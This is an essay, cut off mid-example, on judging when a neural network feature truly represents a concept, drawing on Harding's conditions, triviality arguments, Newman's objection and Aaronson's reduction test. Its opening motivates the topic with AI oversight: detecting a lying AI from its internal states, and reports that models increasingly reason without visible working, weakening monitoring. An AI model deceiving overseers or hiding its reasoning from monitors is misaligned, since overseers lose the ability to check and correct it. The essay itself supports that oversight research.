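# When a neural network feature really represents a concept: telling computational reductions from arbitrary labels

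## What is claimed when a feature is said to represent a concept

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical parameters. Engineers design the training procedure but don't set the parameters by hand, so they don't know in advance what method the trained network will follow. Interpretability is the study of that method. Researchers in the field often report that some pattern of activity inside the network represents a concept, such as whether a sentence has a plural subject, where the pieces stand on a game board, or whether a statement is true.

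Safety research relies on findings of this kind. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe a strategy for catching a lying AI system by finding the internal states that correspond to its beliefs and checking them for mismatches with its output. The alternative is to monitor what the system does and writes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) note in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that it is now common to have a language model review an AI agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. In December 2026 their employer, the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties such monitoring depends on are weakening. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026),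 the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved mathematics problems that would take strong competition students an estimated 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for models tested earlier. If models write down less of their reasoning, overseers may have to rely more on internal activity, which makes it more important that the labels on that activity are right.

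### Activations, directions and the tools for studying them

A network processes an input in a series of steps called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses to compute its own list. In a language model, each layer produces one list for every word or word fragment in the text. In a transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, each layer adds its result to a running total, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones.

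A list of *d* numbers is a vector, a point in a space of *d* dimensions. To measure how far an activation extends along a direction in that space, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. For example, if the activation is (2, 0, −1) and the direction is (0.6, 0, −0.8), the result is 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2. Researchers are interested in directions, which can involve many neurons at once, because single units, or neurons, often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

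The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that networks represent concepts as directions in their activations. In its weak form, some concepts correspond to a direction: the measurement just described gives the strength of the concept, and adding or subtracting the direction shifts the network's behaviour accordingly. In its strong form, all concepts work this way, and an activation *h* is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions, *h* ≈ Σ αᵢφᵢ, where the strengths αᵢ depend on the input. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak form and substantial evidence against the strong one. In one counterexample to the strong form, Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of the activation stored which symbol had appeared, and its size stored the symbol's position. The case against the strong form was less clear for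 large language models. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a non-linear form in a pretrained model, though some features in these models need several dimensions at once.

Researchers study activations with four main tools.

- A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from activations. Researchers record the activations for many sentences, label each sentence as having a singular or a plural subject, fit the probe to some of them and measure its accuracy on the rest.
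- A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A person or a language model then names each direction, usually after looking at the inputs on which it is active.
- An attribution score is a number for how much an input word or an internal unit contributed to an output, according to some rule. One rule measures how fast the output changes when the input changes slightly. Different rules can give very different scores for the same prediction.
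- An intervention changes the activations while the network is running, for instance by deleting everything along one direction, and records what happens to the output.

### The dispute over the word "feature"

Researchers usually call whatever represents a concept a feature, but they disagree about what the word means. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) defines them as human-interpretable properties that the activations encode. The first definition makes a feature part of the network, while the second makes it a property of the input. Williams and colleagues trace the confusion to a distinction philosophers of mind draw between the vehicle of a representation (the internal item that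 carries the information) and its content (what the information is about). What a model represents and what form its vehicles take are separate research questions.

People who use "feature" to mean the vehicle still differ on what qualifies. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word for a unit of a sparse autoencoder and treats the unit's relation to human concepts as an open question. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as any subspace of a network's representations, meaningful or not. Barez and colleagues are much stricter, requiring that the structure's activity both predict the concept and be causally relevant to it. A direction that correlates with plural subjects but has no effect on anything is therefore a feature under Joshi and colleagues' definition, but not a feature of plurality under Barez and colleagues'.

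Some of this disagreement is substantive. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct list of features, which part of the field hopes to find. Sparse autoencoders find more or fewer features, at finer or coarser grain, depending on the experimenter's settings, and there is no principled basis for choosing among the results. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention, which may vary with the purpose.

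Here, a "feature" is a unit, direction or region that someone proposes as one meaningful part of the computation, and a "concept" is a property whose value can be stated without looking at the network. These definitions are safer for judging a claim than more demanding ones, because they leave "this feature represents that concept" as a hypothesis that could be false.

### The parts of one claim

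In the claim "this direction represents whether the subject is plural," for example, the feature is a particular direction at a particular layer and word position. The concept is the grammatical number of the subject, which anyone who knows English can work out from the input sentence alone.

A readout map is the function that connects them, turning activations into values of the concept. Here, it might measure the activation along the direction and return "plural" if the result exceeds a threshold. Reports often leave the readout map unstated, yet it matters a great deal. A threshold on one number does almost no computation, but a large neural network used as the readout map might be working out the grammar itself.

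The claim also covers some range of inputs. In sentences like "the man waves" and "the children wave", the subject is also the noun nearest the verb, so a direction that tracked only the most recent noun would match the subject labels perfectly. "The man with the children waves" separates the two hypotheses, because the subject is "man" but the most recent noun is "children". Joshi and colleagues make the same point about honesty and formality. If the honest statements in the test set also tend to be formal, the data fit either label. They conclude that a label belongs to a feature together with the examples used to contrast it, not to the feature alone.

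Last comes the role that the feature is supposed to play in the network. The word "represents" hides most of its ambiguity here.

### Three strengths of claim

The weakest claim is that the concept can be decoded from the activations. If a probe accurately predicts grammatical number on new sentences, for example, then number can be decoded. The network may still not use that information, since number might be recoverable only as a by-product of something else the network computes.

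A stronger reading is that the network uses the concept. If the direction carries grammatical number and later layers depend on it, changing the activation along that direction should change the verb. Only an intervention can show this, and even a successful one does not show that the direction is the only or the complete form in which the model encodes the concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where a direction can steer a language model towards or away from refusing requests without being the only or the complete way the model encodes it.

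The strongest claim is that the network implements an algorithm in which the concept is a variable. A simple example is an algorithm that finds the subject, stores its number, and chooses the matching verb form. Geiger and colleagues treat this as a causal claim, which holds when the algorithm and the network respond alike to matched interventions, a relation called causal abstraction. This is a much stronger claim than that the network uses a direction, because a direction could affect the verb in a network that mostly relies on memorised pairings of nouns and verbs and never carries out anything like those steps.

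Researchers often prove one of these claims and assert another. Williams and colleagues document a well-known case. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on a language model's activations and presented evidence that the probes could decode whether input statements were true or false. They described this as extracting the model's "internal belief" and titled the paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. But knowing and lying require more than decodable information. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that a state that merely carries information is not a belief until someone shows that it drives behaviour.

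In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues measured how often the wording of a claim goes beyond what the method can support. They used the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", whose rungs are, from lowest to highest, correlations, effects of interventions, and statements about what would have happened in a particular case. Of the claims they could score, 53.5% were worded as if they belonged on a higher rung than the method can support. In 12.4%, the gap was two rungs, typically because a probing result was reported as "the model encodes X".

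The classifying behind this figure was done by language models, with partial human checks. The models were instructed to count "encodes" and "represents" as top-rung claims, even though researchers often use "encodes" loosely to mean "is decodable from". The share falls to 47.0% when such conventional phrases are treated more leniently. Joshi and colleagues also warn against taking the result as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable, but it does mean that the verb in an abstract is a poor guide to what the experiments established.

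### Harding's three conditions

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, turns three conditions that are widely accepted in the philosophy of cognitive science into tests for neural networks. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. One of Harding's illustrations is a thought experiment about plurals, in which the language model BERT has to fill in the verb after "The man with the children" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave".

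Harding counts the information condition as met when someone can find a probe that succeeds on unseen inputs. A bound from information theory justifies this. The information that activations *h* carry about a label *Z* is I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h), the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation minus the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss is always at least H(Z|h). If half the sentences have plural subjects, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.1 bit shows that the activations carry at least 0.9 bit about grammatical number.

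The use condition calls for an intervention that removes the information about number and leaves everything else alone. Every plausible probe for number should become less certain, while probes for other properties should give nearly the same answers. The output should then get worse in the specific way expected from losing number. Suppose the model gave "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. After the intervention it should give each about 50%. If it instead gives 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", its performance has also dropped, but it still distinguishes singular from plural, so the drop is no evidence for the claim. Leaving everything else alone is hard because an edit aimed at number might also damage the activation's information about sentence structure, which would make the verb predictions worse for a different reason.

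To find misrepresentation, researchers look at the network's mistakes. Suppose BERT had preferred "wave". One possible explanation is that the activation was in its plural state even though the subject, "man", is singular. To test this, a researcher shifts the activation until the probes for number give "singular", keeps the other probes' outputs fixed, and checks whether BERT's preference shifts toward "waves". If it does, the activation had misrepresented the subject's number. An activation pattern that carries no information about number cannot misrepresent it, because it does not represent number at all.

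No experiment can try every plausible probe or control for every other property. Harding therefore treats the tests as an ideal that real experiments approach, so support for a claim comes in degrees. Harding also offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition.

The third condition is contested, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it while keeping similar versions of the other two. Harding included it because, in Harding's view, representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation should explain its failures. The objection is that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success within a particular task, so accuracy and inaccuracy alone do not explain success or failure, and a test for representation need not include them.

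That may be right about explanation, but the condition also limits an investigator's freedom to redefine the concept to fit the activations. This matters in Geiger and colleagues' discussion of networks that follow an algorithm imperfectly. Suppose a direction is in its plural state for every plural subject and also for one odd sentence with a singular subject. It could be described as representing plurality and getting one sentence wrong, or as representing "plural, or this particular sentence" and never being wrong. The second description fits the activations better, but Geiger and colleagues suggest reasons to prefer the first: plurality is a simpler concept, it may predict more, and the larger system may treat the odd case as an error to correct. Without some such reason, an investigator can keep redefining the concept until it matches whatever the activations do. Triviality arguments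 in the philosophy of computation take this freedom to its limit.

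## The triviality arguments about computation and the main replies

Many philosophers and cognitive scientists think of the mind as a kind of program that the brain runs. Assessing that idea requires knowing what it takes for a physical object to run, or implement, a program. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an influential answer in the 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls it the "simple mapping account". On this account, an object implements a computation if its physical states can be paired with the computation's states so that the two go through matching steps. If the computation goes from A to B, whenever the object is in a state paired with A, it must next enter a state paired with B.

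Triviality arguments are meant to show that if any pairing of physical states with computational states counts as implementation, every sufficiently complex object implements every computation. We would then learn nothing about a brain from being told that it runs a certain program, since the same would be true of a rock.

### From a pail of water to Putnam's theorem

The philosopher Ian Hinckfuss came up with an early triviality argument, which William Lycan first discussed in print in 1981. A pail of water contains so many microscopic processes that some of them might happen to match the steps of a human program for a short time.

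Hinckfuss's version depends on luck. Putnam used a construction instead in the appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), and presented it as a theorem that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton that has no inputs or outputs. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a finite list of states and a rule that gives the next state.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through Putnam's proof, which has two physical premises. The first is that an ordinary system is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation and gravity from some natural clock always affect it. The second is a principle of continuity, which Putnam uses to argue that each stage of the system's history causes the next.

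An investigator can match a rock's states between 12:00 and 12:07 to those of an automaton that alternates between two states, running through ABABABA. Let *s*₁ be the set of all total states the rock passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to *s*₇. These sets don't overlap, because the rock never repeats a state. The investigator defines *a* as "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇" and *b* as "*s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆", then pairs *a* with A and *b* with B. The rock goes through *abababa*, as the automaton requires. For an automaton that runs through ABCABCA, the investigator would group the same seven sets differently. The rock puts no constraint on the grouping, because the investigator chooses it already knowing both sequences.

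Putnam accepted that inputs and outputs can't be paired so freely, so his result for automata that have them is weaker. He argued that any object with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. Chalmers shows how strange this is by comparing a machine that outputs zero for every number with one that calculates exhaustively whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If Putnam is right, any object that implements the first machine also implements the second. This weaker result is the more worrying one for interpretability, because researchers already know how a network behaves and want to know which of many possible methods it uses to produce that behaviour.

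Searle (1990) claimed in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecule movements in it had the same form as the program. He gave no construction to show this. He traced the problem to how people define computers. A carburettor is defined by the physical effect it produces, so nobody thinks one could be made out of pigeons, but he argued that a computer is defined as anything to which an observer can assign 0s and 1s in the right way. Searle conceded that a tighter definition could probably stop the wall from counting as running every program. He thought the deeper problem would remain, because physical states would still be symbols only for someone who treated them as symbols.

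Chalmers replies that the observer chooses which description to check, but whether the object satisfies it is an objective matter. Most objects satisfy several simple descriptions at once, which is harmless as long as few objects satisfy any given complex one. The reply therefore needs a definition of implementation strict enough to rule out most objects for any given complex computation.

### Relabelling four states

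A smaller example, a box with two switches and two lamps, shows where the freedom comes from. Each lamp lights up when its own switch is on. The switches have four settings, *s*₁ to *s*₄, and the lamps have four patterns, *t*₁ to *t*₄. Setting *s*₁ always produces *t*₁, *s*₂ produces *t*₂, and so on.

Let σ be any permutation of the numbers 1 to 4, which is a rule that sends each number to one of the four, with no two going to the same one. Each setting *sᵢ* gets the label *i*, and each pattern *tᵢ* gets the label σ(*i*). If σ adds 1 to each number but sends 4 to 1, the labels are as follows.

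| Switches | Input label | Lamps | Output label |
|---|---|---|---|
| both off (*s*₁) | 1 | both off (*t*₁) | 2 |
| right on (*s*₂) | 2 | right on (*t*₂) | 3 |
| left on (*s*₃) | 3 | left on (*t*₃) | 4 |
| both on (*s*₄) | 4 | both on (*t*₄) | 1 |

Under these labels the box adds one, but with different output labels the same wiring would subtract one, swap 1 and 4, or compute any other of the 24 permutations of the four numbers.

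The investigator is free to choose the labels in the last column. Filling them in requires working out σ(*i*) for every row, so the investigator does the addition on paper before anyone touches a switch. Picking one of the 24 possible columns takes log₂ 24, or about 4.6, bits of information, exactly the amount needed to specify σ, so the labels contain all the information about σ. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson builds on this point in his reply to the triviality arguments, asking whether the mapping itself performs the computation.

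The box's one contribution is to give different inputs different lamp patterns. If *s*₂ and *s*₃ produced the same lamp pattern, no labelling of the patterns could give them different outputs. If the investigator had to fix the output labels in advance, say by giving each lamp pattern the number of the matching switch setting, the box would compute only the rule that returns every number unchanged.

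### Inputs that never occurred

The most common reply to Putnam is that a real implementation must also go through the right states in circumstances that didn't arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a rock that warms up in the morning sun. If its successive temperatures are labeled 0, 1, 0, 1, the rock seems to alternate between two states. But at the same temperature in the evening, the rock would cool down, so the temperature doesn't reliably lead to the next "state".

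Chalmers finds two faults of this kind in Putnam's construction. First, the rock's path through its states depends on its surroundings, so a slightly different gust of wind could have changed it. Second, Putnam's mapping covers only a trace, the sequence of states on one run, and an automaton usually has other states that it doesn't visit on that run.

Chalmers then shows that adding a clock and a dial to the object is enough to repair these faults. The clock is a part that reliably goes through a long series of states, and the dial is a part that stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, he pairs the clock's ticks with the states on the automaton's actual run. If the run misses a state, he pairs that state with the first tick at dial position 2 and the following ticks with the states that come after it, and he repeats this with further dial positions until every state is paired.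 All the required "what if" statements are then true, so every object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no inputs.

Inputs make this harder because the next state then depends on them. Adding a third part, an input memory, gets around that. It enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, as a list of everything received so far would. If we map each recorded history to the state the automaton would be in after that history, the mapping works for every input, including ones that never occur. So the machine that always outputs zero, with a memory and a dial attached, implements the machine that tests for primes. Chalmers calls this quite counterintuitive, but accepts that it follows as long as the definition treats each state as a single unstructured item.

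The box with the lamps doesn't need the extra parts, because all four switch settings give the right label and each setting causes its lamp pattern.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Jack Copeland objects that Putnam constructs his mappings after the fact. A legitimate modeller first identifies the physical states and fixes the mapping, then uses the computation to generate descriptions of later states. This objection is strong against a mapping that is only a table of past states, because such a table has no entry for anything new. It is weaker against the box, whose table is complete after four rows.

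Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects the view that unrealised possibilities matter. He gives up Putnam's full conclusion but defends a weaker one, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton as it executes a program. This could matter a great deal to whether a particular run of a program is conscious, but it matters much less in interpretability, where people want to know what a network will do on inputs they haven't tried.

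### Splitting the state into parts

Chalmers's own solution requires more internal structure. In a combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list of components, [*S*¹, …, *S*ⁿ], and the rules say how each component's next value depends on the current components and the inputs. To implement one, an object must have a separate physical region for each component, and the causal relations among the regions must match the rules for every combination of values.

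This rules out most of the relabellings of the box. We can write the numbers 1 to 4 as pairs of binary digits, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and require each lamp to stand for one digit. The investigator can still choose which lamp stands for which digit, and whether "lit" means 0 or 1 for each lamp. That leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 24 permutations. "Add one" is not among them. Its results are 01, 10, 11 and 00, so the left digit is 1 when exactly one of the two switches is on. To show that digit, one lamp would have to depend on both switches, and neither lamp does. The box therefore fails the condition because it has no mechanism for carrying a digit, which a test of whether it adds should check.

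It also defeats the simple version of the input memory, even if every component keeps its own record of the inputs. When a component's next value is supposed to depend on the other components, its own record isn't enough, and the mapping fails as soon as someone recombines the parts in a new way. A contrived mapping can still succeed if every component records the previous state of all the components. With three components, though, the records triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer, and the system would soon grow larger than the known universe.

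Chalmers admits that such monsters still count as implementations under his definition, but thinks they shouldn't. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details open. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, points out that even theories that block universal implementation allow that one physical system could implement several different complex automata at once. Chalmers had already accepted this, and compares it to a computer that runs two programs. Evidence that a network implements one algorithm is therefore not automatically evidence that it doesn't implement another.

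The requirement of separate regions may also be too strict. For example, computers with virtual memory still compute, even though they move a variable's value to wherever there is space. But Chalmers shows that we can't drop the requirement entirely. If each component's value can depend on the whole physical state through an arbitrary mapping, the division into components exists only in the description, and the definition becomes as weak as the one for unstructured states. He leaves open how far we can relax the requirement.

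### Natural groupings

Putnam's state *a* is a strange collection of whatever the rock happened to be doing in four separate minutes. Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that the physical states paired with one computational state should resemble each other. Chalmers is sceptical of this sort of reply because he doubts that there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could rule out such collections.

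Anderson and Piccinini (2024) offer a more precise criterion, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia. Knowing a system's exact physical state should tell us neither more nor less about how the computation will unfold than knowing its computational state. The warming rock fails this test because we can tell from its temperature, but not from the label "0", whether it is in its first 0 state or its second.

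Dehghani (2026), in *Autonomous Physical Computation*, proposes a condition with a similar purpose. If *F* is the physical process, *G* the abstract rule and Π the map from physical states to labels, then Π(*F*(*x*)) must equal *G*(Π(*x*)). Running the process and then reading the label must give the same answer as reading the label and then applying the rule. The labelled states must also be physically well separated, with transitions that withstand noise. According to Dehghani, the equation separates computation from arbitrary relabelling.

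The equation can't do that alone, because the box satisfies it. If *F* takes *sᵢ* to *tᵢ* and *G* is σ, then Π(*F*(*sᵢ*)) = σ(*i*) = *G*(Π(*sᵢ*)). A well-made box also withstands noise. It meets the conditions set by Godfrey-Smith and by Anderson and Piccinini too, since each label belongs to just one switch setting or lamp pattern. Such conditions rule out gerrymandered groups of states, but they don't prevent an investigator from giving arbitrary names to natural groups.

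### Fixing the content first

One could stop the renaming by requiring that the states already mean something. Oron Shagrir and Mark Sprevak, among others, defend the semantic account of computation, which says that only representations can be computational states. If the lit lamps already stand for particular numbers, nobody is free to relabel them, so there is a fact about whether the box adds one.

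This works only if meaning is itself objective. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, if anything can represent anything under a suitable interpretation, the triviality problem returns. Interpretability researchers also can't choose the mapping by assuming what an activation represents, because that is what they are testing. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the dependence is often reversed, so that the content of an internal state depends partly on which algorithm the system implements.

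Other philosophers have given up on finding a definition of implementation that settles every case. *Computation in Context* (2024) treats implementation as relative to a scheme for labelling states. Once the scheme is fixed, the box no longer computes all 24 permutations, but we still need a reason to prefer one scheme over another. *Computational Implementation* (2016) treats physical realisation as a primitive concept that we can clarify without reducing it to anything else, as with cause or knowledge. That may be the right attitude for philosophy, but it doesn't give investigators a test for implementation.

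The mechanistic account appeals to function instead of meaning. It defines a computing system as a mechanism whose parts have the function of processing certain states according to certain rules. This lets it count a malfunction as a mistake. If a computer programmed to compute *f* malfunctions and gives a different result, the mechanistic account says it has failed to compute *f*, while the causal account says only that it has computed some other function *g*. Such an independent standard would also stop an investigator from redefining a concept whenever the activations don't match it, provided that one can say what function a network's internal parts have.

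### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman had found much the same problem in 1928, in a debate about scientific knowledge. Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* that we know only the structure of the external world, meaning that we know there are relations with certain formal properties but not what those relations are. According to Votsis's *Is Structure Not Enough*, Newman replied that this claim is either trivial or false. His objection went almost unnoticed until Demopoulos and Friedman revived it in 1985.

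The claim that some relation puts four pebbles in order, from first to last, is trivial if a relation is just a set of pairs. We can number the pebbles 1 to 4 in any way we like and let the relation hold between two pebbles whenever the first has the lower number. There are 24 ways to number them, and each gives a different relation. So all we learn about the pebbles from the claim is that there are four.

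The objection also applies to whole theories. The Ramsey sentence of a theory replaces its theoretical terms with "there are some properties and relations such that…". *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) states formally that such a sentence is true exactly when the theory has a model of the right size that fits the observations, so beyond its observable predictions, the sentence constrains only how many things there are.

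Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes this reading of Russell from one on which the objection loses its force. If we replace all the theory's terms with "there is some relation", what remains is only a claim about how many objects there are. If our knowledge instead picks out the structure of the relations that hold between the objects, it is far from trivial. For example, "heavier than" arranges the pebbles in a line only if no two have the same weight, so the claim that it does could turn out to be false. The claim gains content when someone names the relation without first checking which relation would make it true.

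### The same freedom in neural networks

The claim that some readout map turns these activations into values of the concept has the form that Newman criticised. If any function can serve as the readout map, the claim is true as long as no two inputs with the same activations differ in the concept. In a large language model, different sentences almost always produce at least slightly different activations, so a readout map will exist for grammatical number, but also for whether the number of letters in the sentence is prime.

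Requiring a simple readout map gives only limited protection against arbitrary labels, because activation space is so large. Suppose a layer produces 4,096 numbers, and a researcher has 4,000 sentences whose activations are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. There are 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ ways to label those sentences "yes" or "no", and for each one, some direction and threshold reproduce the labels perfectly. A perfect fit to those sentences is therefore no better evidence for "plural" than for labels assigned by coin flips. Testing on new sentences can distinguish the two, since a direction fitted to coin flips will get only about half of them right. This test applies Copeland's requirement that the mapping stay fixed when it is used to make predictions.

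Investigators also choose where to look, often already knowing which labels they want to find. Chalmers's main safeguard, a separate region for each component, is hard to apply to neural networks because a direction can involve thousands of neurons and share them with other directions. Researchers therefore often change coordinates before looking for an algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues show that under a very general definition of abstraction, any invertible recoding of a system's variables yields a model that counts as equivalent to the system. They warn that loose constraints on the mapping may allow too many claims about representation. Their worry is justified, because under a theorem from 2025, unrestricted mappings can match any network to any algorithm.

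Networks are easier to investigate than rocks in some ways. Researchers can run a network on any input and set its activations to any value, so they can test what would have happened under other conditions. A language model's inputs and outputs are also words with established meanings, so the investigator can choose only how to interpret the activations between them.

Finally, the label is a human word, and calling a direction "deception" creates expectations about it, whereas changing a lamp pattern's label from "2" to "3" doesn't change what anyone expects from the box. People will expect the direction to be active, for instance, when someone bluffs at poker or quotes a misleading statistic, and inactive when a novelist makes something up. A match on a few thousand labelled sentences doesn't establish any of this unless the sentences include such cases.

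## Aaronson's test: does the mapping do the work itself?

The box with two lamps can "compute" any permutation because the person writing the labels has already worked out the permutation. Aaronson (2011) builds a test on this fact in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. In his example, the laws of physics take each possible initial state of a waterfall to a different final state, just as the box's wiring takes each switch setting to a different lamp pattern. With suitable labels, the waterfall therefore carries out any permutation, including one that stands for a chess program. Aaronson asks how someone would use it to choose a move.

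### Playing chess with a waterfall

The player would have to turn the position on the board into an initial state of the waterfall, let the water fall, and turn the final state back into a move. Computer scientists call this a reduction. It solves one problem (choosing a move) using a solver for another (predicting a waterfall). A reduction is useful only if the encoding and decoding take little computation. In complexity theory, the usual standard is polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as *n*².

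The labels in the triviality argument don't provide an easy way to decode the waterfall's final state. If position 17 calls for move 5, the argument assigns the label "5" to whatever final state the waterfall reaches from initial state 17. To read that label, the player needs either a table listing the right move for every position or some way of working out the move. With either one, the player can get from position 17 to move 5 without the waterfall.

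Aaronson thinks that any other reduction from chess to waterfalls would almost certainly have the same defect. He can't prove this, since a proof would require detailed knowledge of the physics of waterfalls. Instead, he conjectures that for any chess-playing algorithm that can consult a waterfall as an "oracle", a device that answers questions on request, there is another algorithm that plays equally well, needs similar time and memory, and never consults the waterfall. The conjecture also covers algorithms that use the waterfall many times, choosing each new initial state based on earlier results.

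If the conjecture is true, the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess, regardless of who is watching. A chess computer does contribute, because the routine that types in positions and reads out moves can't play chess without it. The box from the triviality argument is like the waterfall. If we copied the output labels onto the switches and unplugged the lamps, the "add one" machine would work as well as before.

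An opponent could hide the chess computation in the way the waterfall's states are written down. If the written description of each final state included the best move for the corresponding position, decoding would be easy and the waterfall would seem indispensable. Aaronson answers in a footnote that every computational problem comes with a commitment about how to write its inputs and outputs. If people wrote whole numbers as lists of their prime factors, factoring would take no work, but nobody would conclude that factoring is easy, because whoever wrote the number down would already have factored it. In the same way, a "waterfall problem" whose encoding requires someone to solve chess is no longer just a problem about waterfalls.

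### Why the reduction has to be weaker than the problem

Complexity theorists had already come across reductions that do all the computation themselves. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one is hard. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm with an oracle for that problem could solve every other problem in NP. Thousands of problems from physics, biology and industry turned out to be NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for all of them.

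Theorists also wanted to identify the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that algorithms can solve in polynomial time. They couldn't reuse the definition from NP, because a reduction that can run for polynomial time can solve any problem in P without the oracle, so every problem in P would count as "P-complete".

The remedy is to use a weaker algorithm for the reduction. One popular choice is LOGSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, the logarithm is about 20. Such an algorithm can keep a few counters and reread the input repeatedly, but it has no room to copy the input. Every problem in LOGSPACE is also in P, because a memory that small has only polynomially many states, and an algorithm that returned to the same state would loop forever.

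This definition makes a real distinction only if LOGSPACE is strictly smaller than P. Aaronson noted in 2011 that theorists strongly believed this but had no proof. The question appears to be still open, although AI systems settled several related ones in the autumn of 2026. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI released a proof that LOGSPACE algorithms gain no power from flipping coins, but that result doesn't separate LOGSPACE from P. Whether P equals NP was also still open on 3 December, according to Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. If LOGSPACE turned out to equal P, theorists would need a still weaker class for their reductions. Aaronson says that weaker reductions almost always suffice in practice.

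He argues that philosophers who call a waterfall's computation equivalent to a chess program's make a substantive claim only if the reductions between them fit within a model of computation too weak to solve either problem. How weak the model should be depends on the problem. Polynomial time is a strict limit for reductions between NP-complete problems, but it is too loose for problems in P because the reduction could solve the problem itself.

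### From waterfalls to networks

Aaronson wrote about waterfalls, and applying his test to neural networks is an extension of it. Let *x* be an input, *h*(*x*) the activation it produces at some layer, and *c*(*x*) the value of a concept. The extended test has two conditions:

- a cheap readout map recovers *c*(*x*) from *h*(*x*);
- no equally cheap readout map recovers *c*(*x*) from *x* itself.

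We can check the second condition by removing the network, as Aaronson removes the waterfall in his conjecture, and using the same kind of readout on the input alone. If it does as well, the match doesn't show that the network contributed anything.

The test is simpler for networks in one respect. A language model takes text in a fixed format, so the investigator can choose only the decoding, whereas the chess player could choose both how to encode positions and how to decode moves.

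The network computes *h*(*x*) from *x*, so the activation never carries more information about the concept than the input does (I(*c*;*h*) ≤ I(*c*;*x*)). The raw text therefore meets Harding's information condition at least as well as any layer, so the comparison can't be about the amount of information. But a network can put the information into a form that is easier to read, an idea that theories of "usable information" make precise.

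For example, the lamps on the box with two switches couldn't show the left digit of "add one", which is 1 when exactly one switch is on. Suppose the simple readouts are weighted sums with a threshold, which give "yes" when *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* ≥ θ, where *a* and *b* are 1 if their switch is on and 0 if it is off. No choice of weights and threshold gives the right digit in all four cases. With both switches off, the sum is 0 and the answer should be "no", so θ must be greater than 0. Each switch alone should give "yes", so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each be at least θ. But then both switches together give at least 2θ, which is more than θ, so the readout gives "yes" when it should give "no".

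The original lamps copy the switches, so they don't help. Suppose an electrician rewires the box so that one lamp lights when at least one switch is on, and the other lights only when both are on.

| Switches on | Lamp 1 (at least one) | Lamp 2 (both) | Lamp 1 − Lamp 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| exactly one | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Now a weighted sum of the lamps gives the right answer every time, although no weighted sum of the switches does. The rewired box therefore passes the test that the original box fails. It is also a small neural network, with one layer of two units.

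### The remainder of a hidden prime

A commenter on an AI safety forum gave an extreme example in support of linear probes, which take a weighted sum of activations. Suppose a network receives a large number *n* that is the product of two primes, *p* and *q*, with *p* the smaller. If a linear probe can recover the remainder when *p* is divided by 3, the commenter concludes that the network must be doing much of the computation needed to factor *n*.

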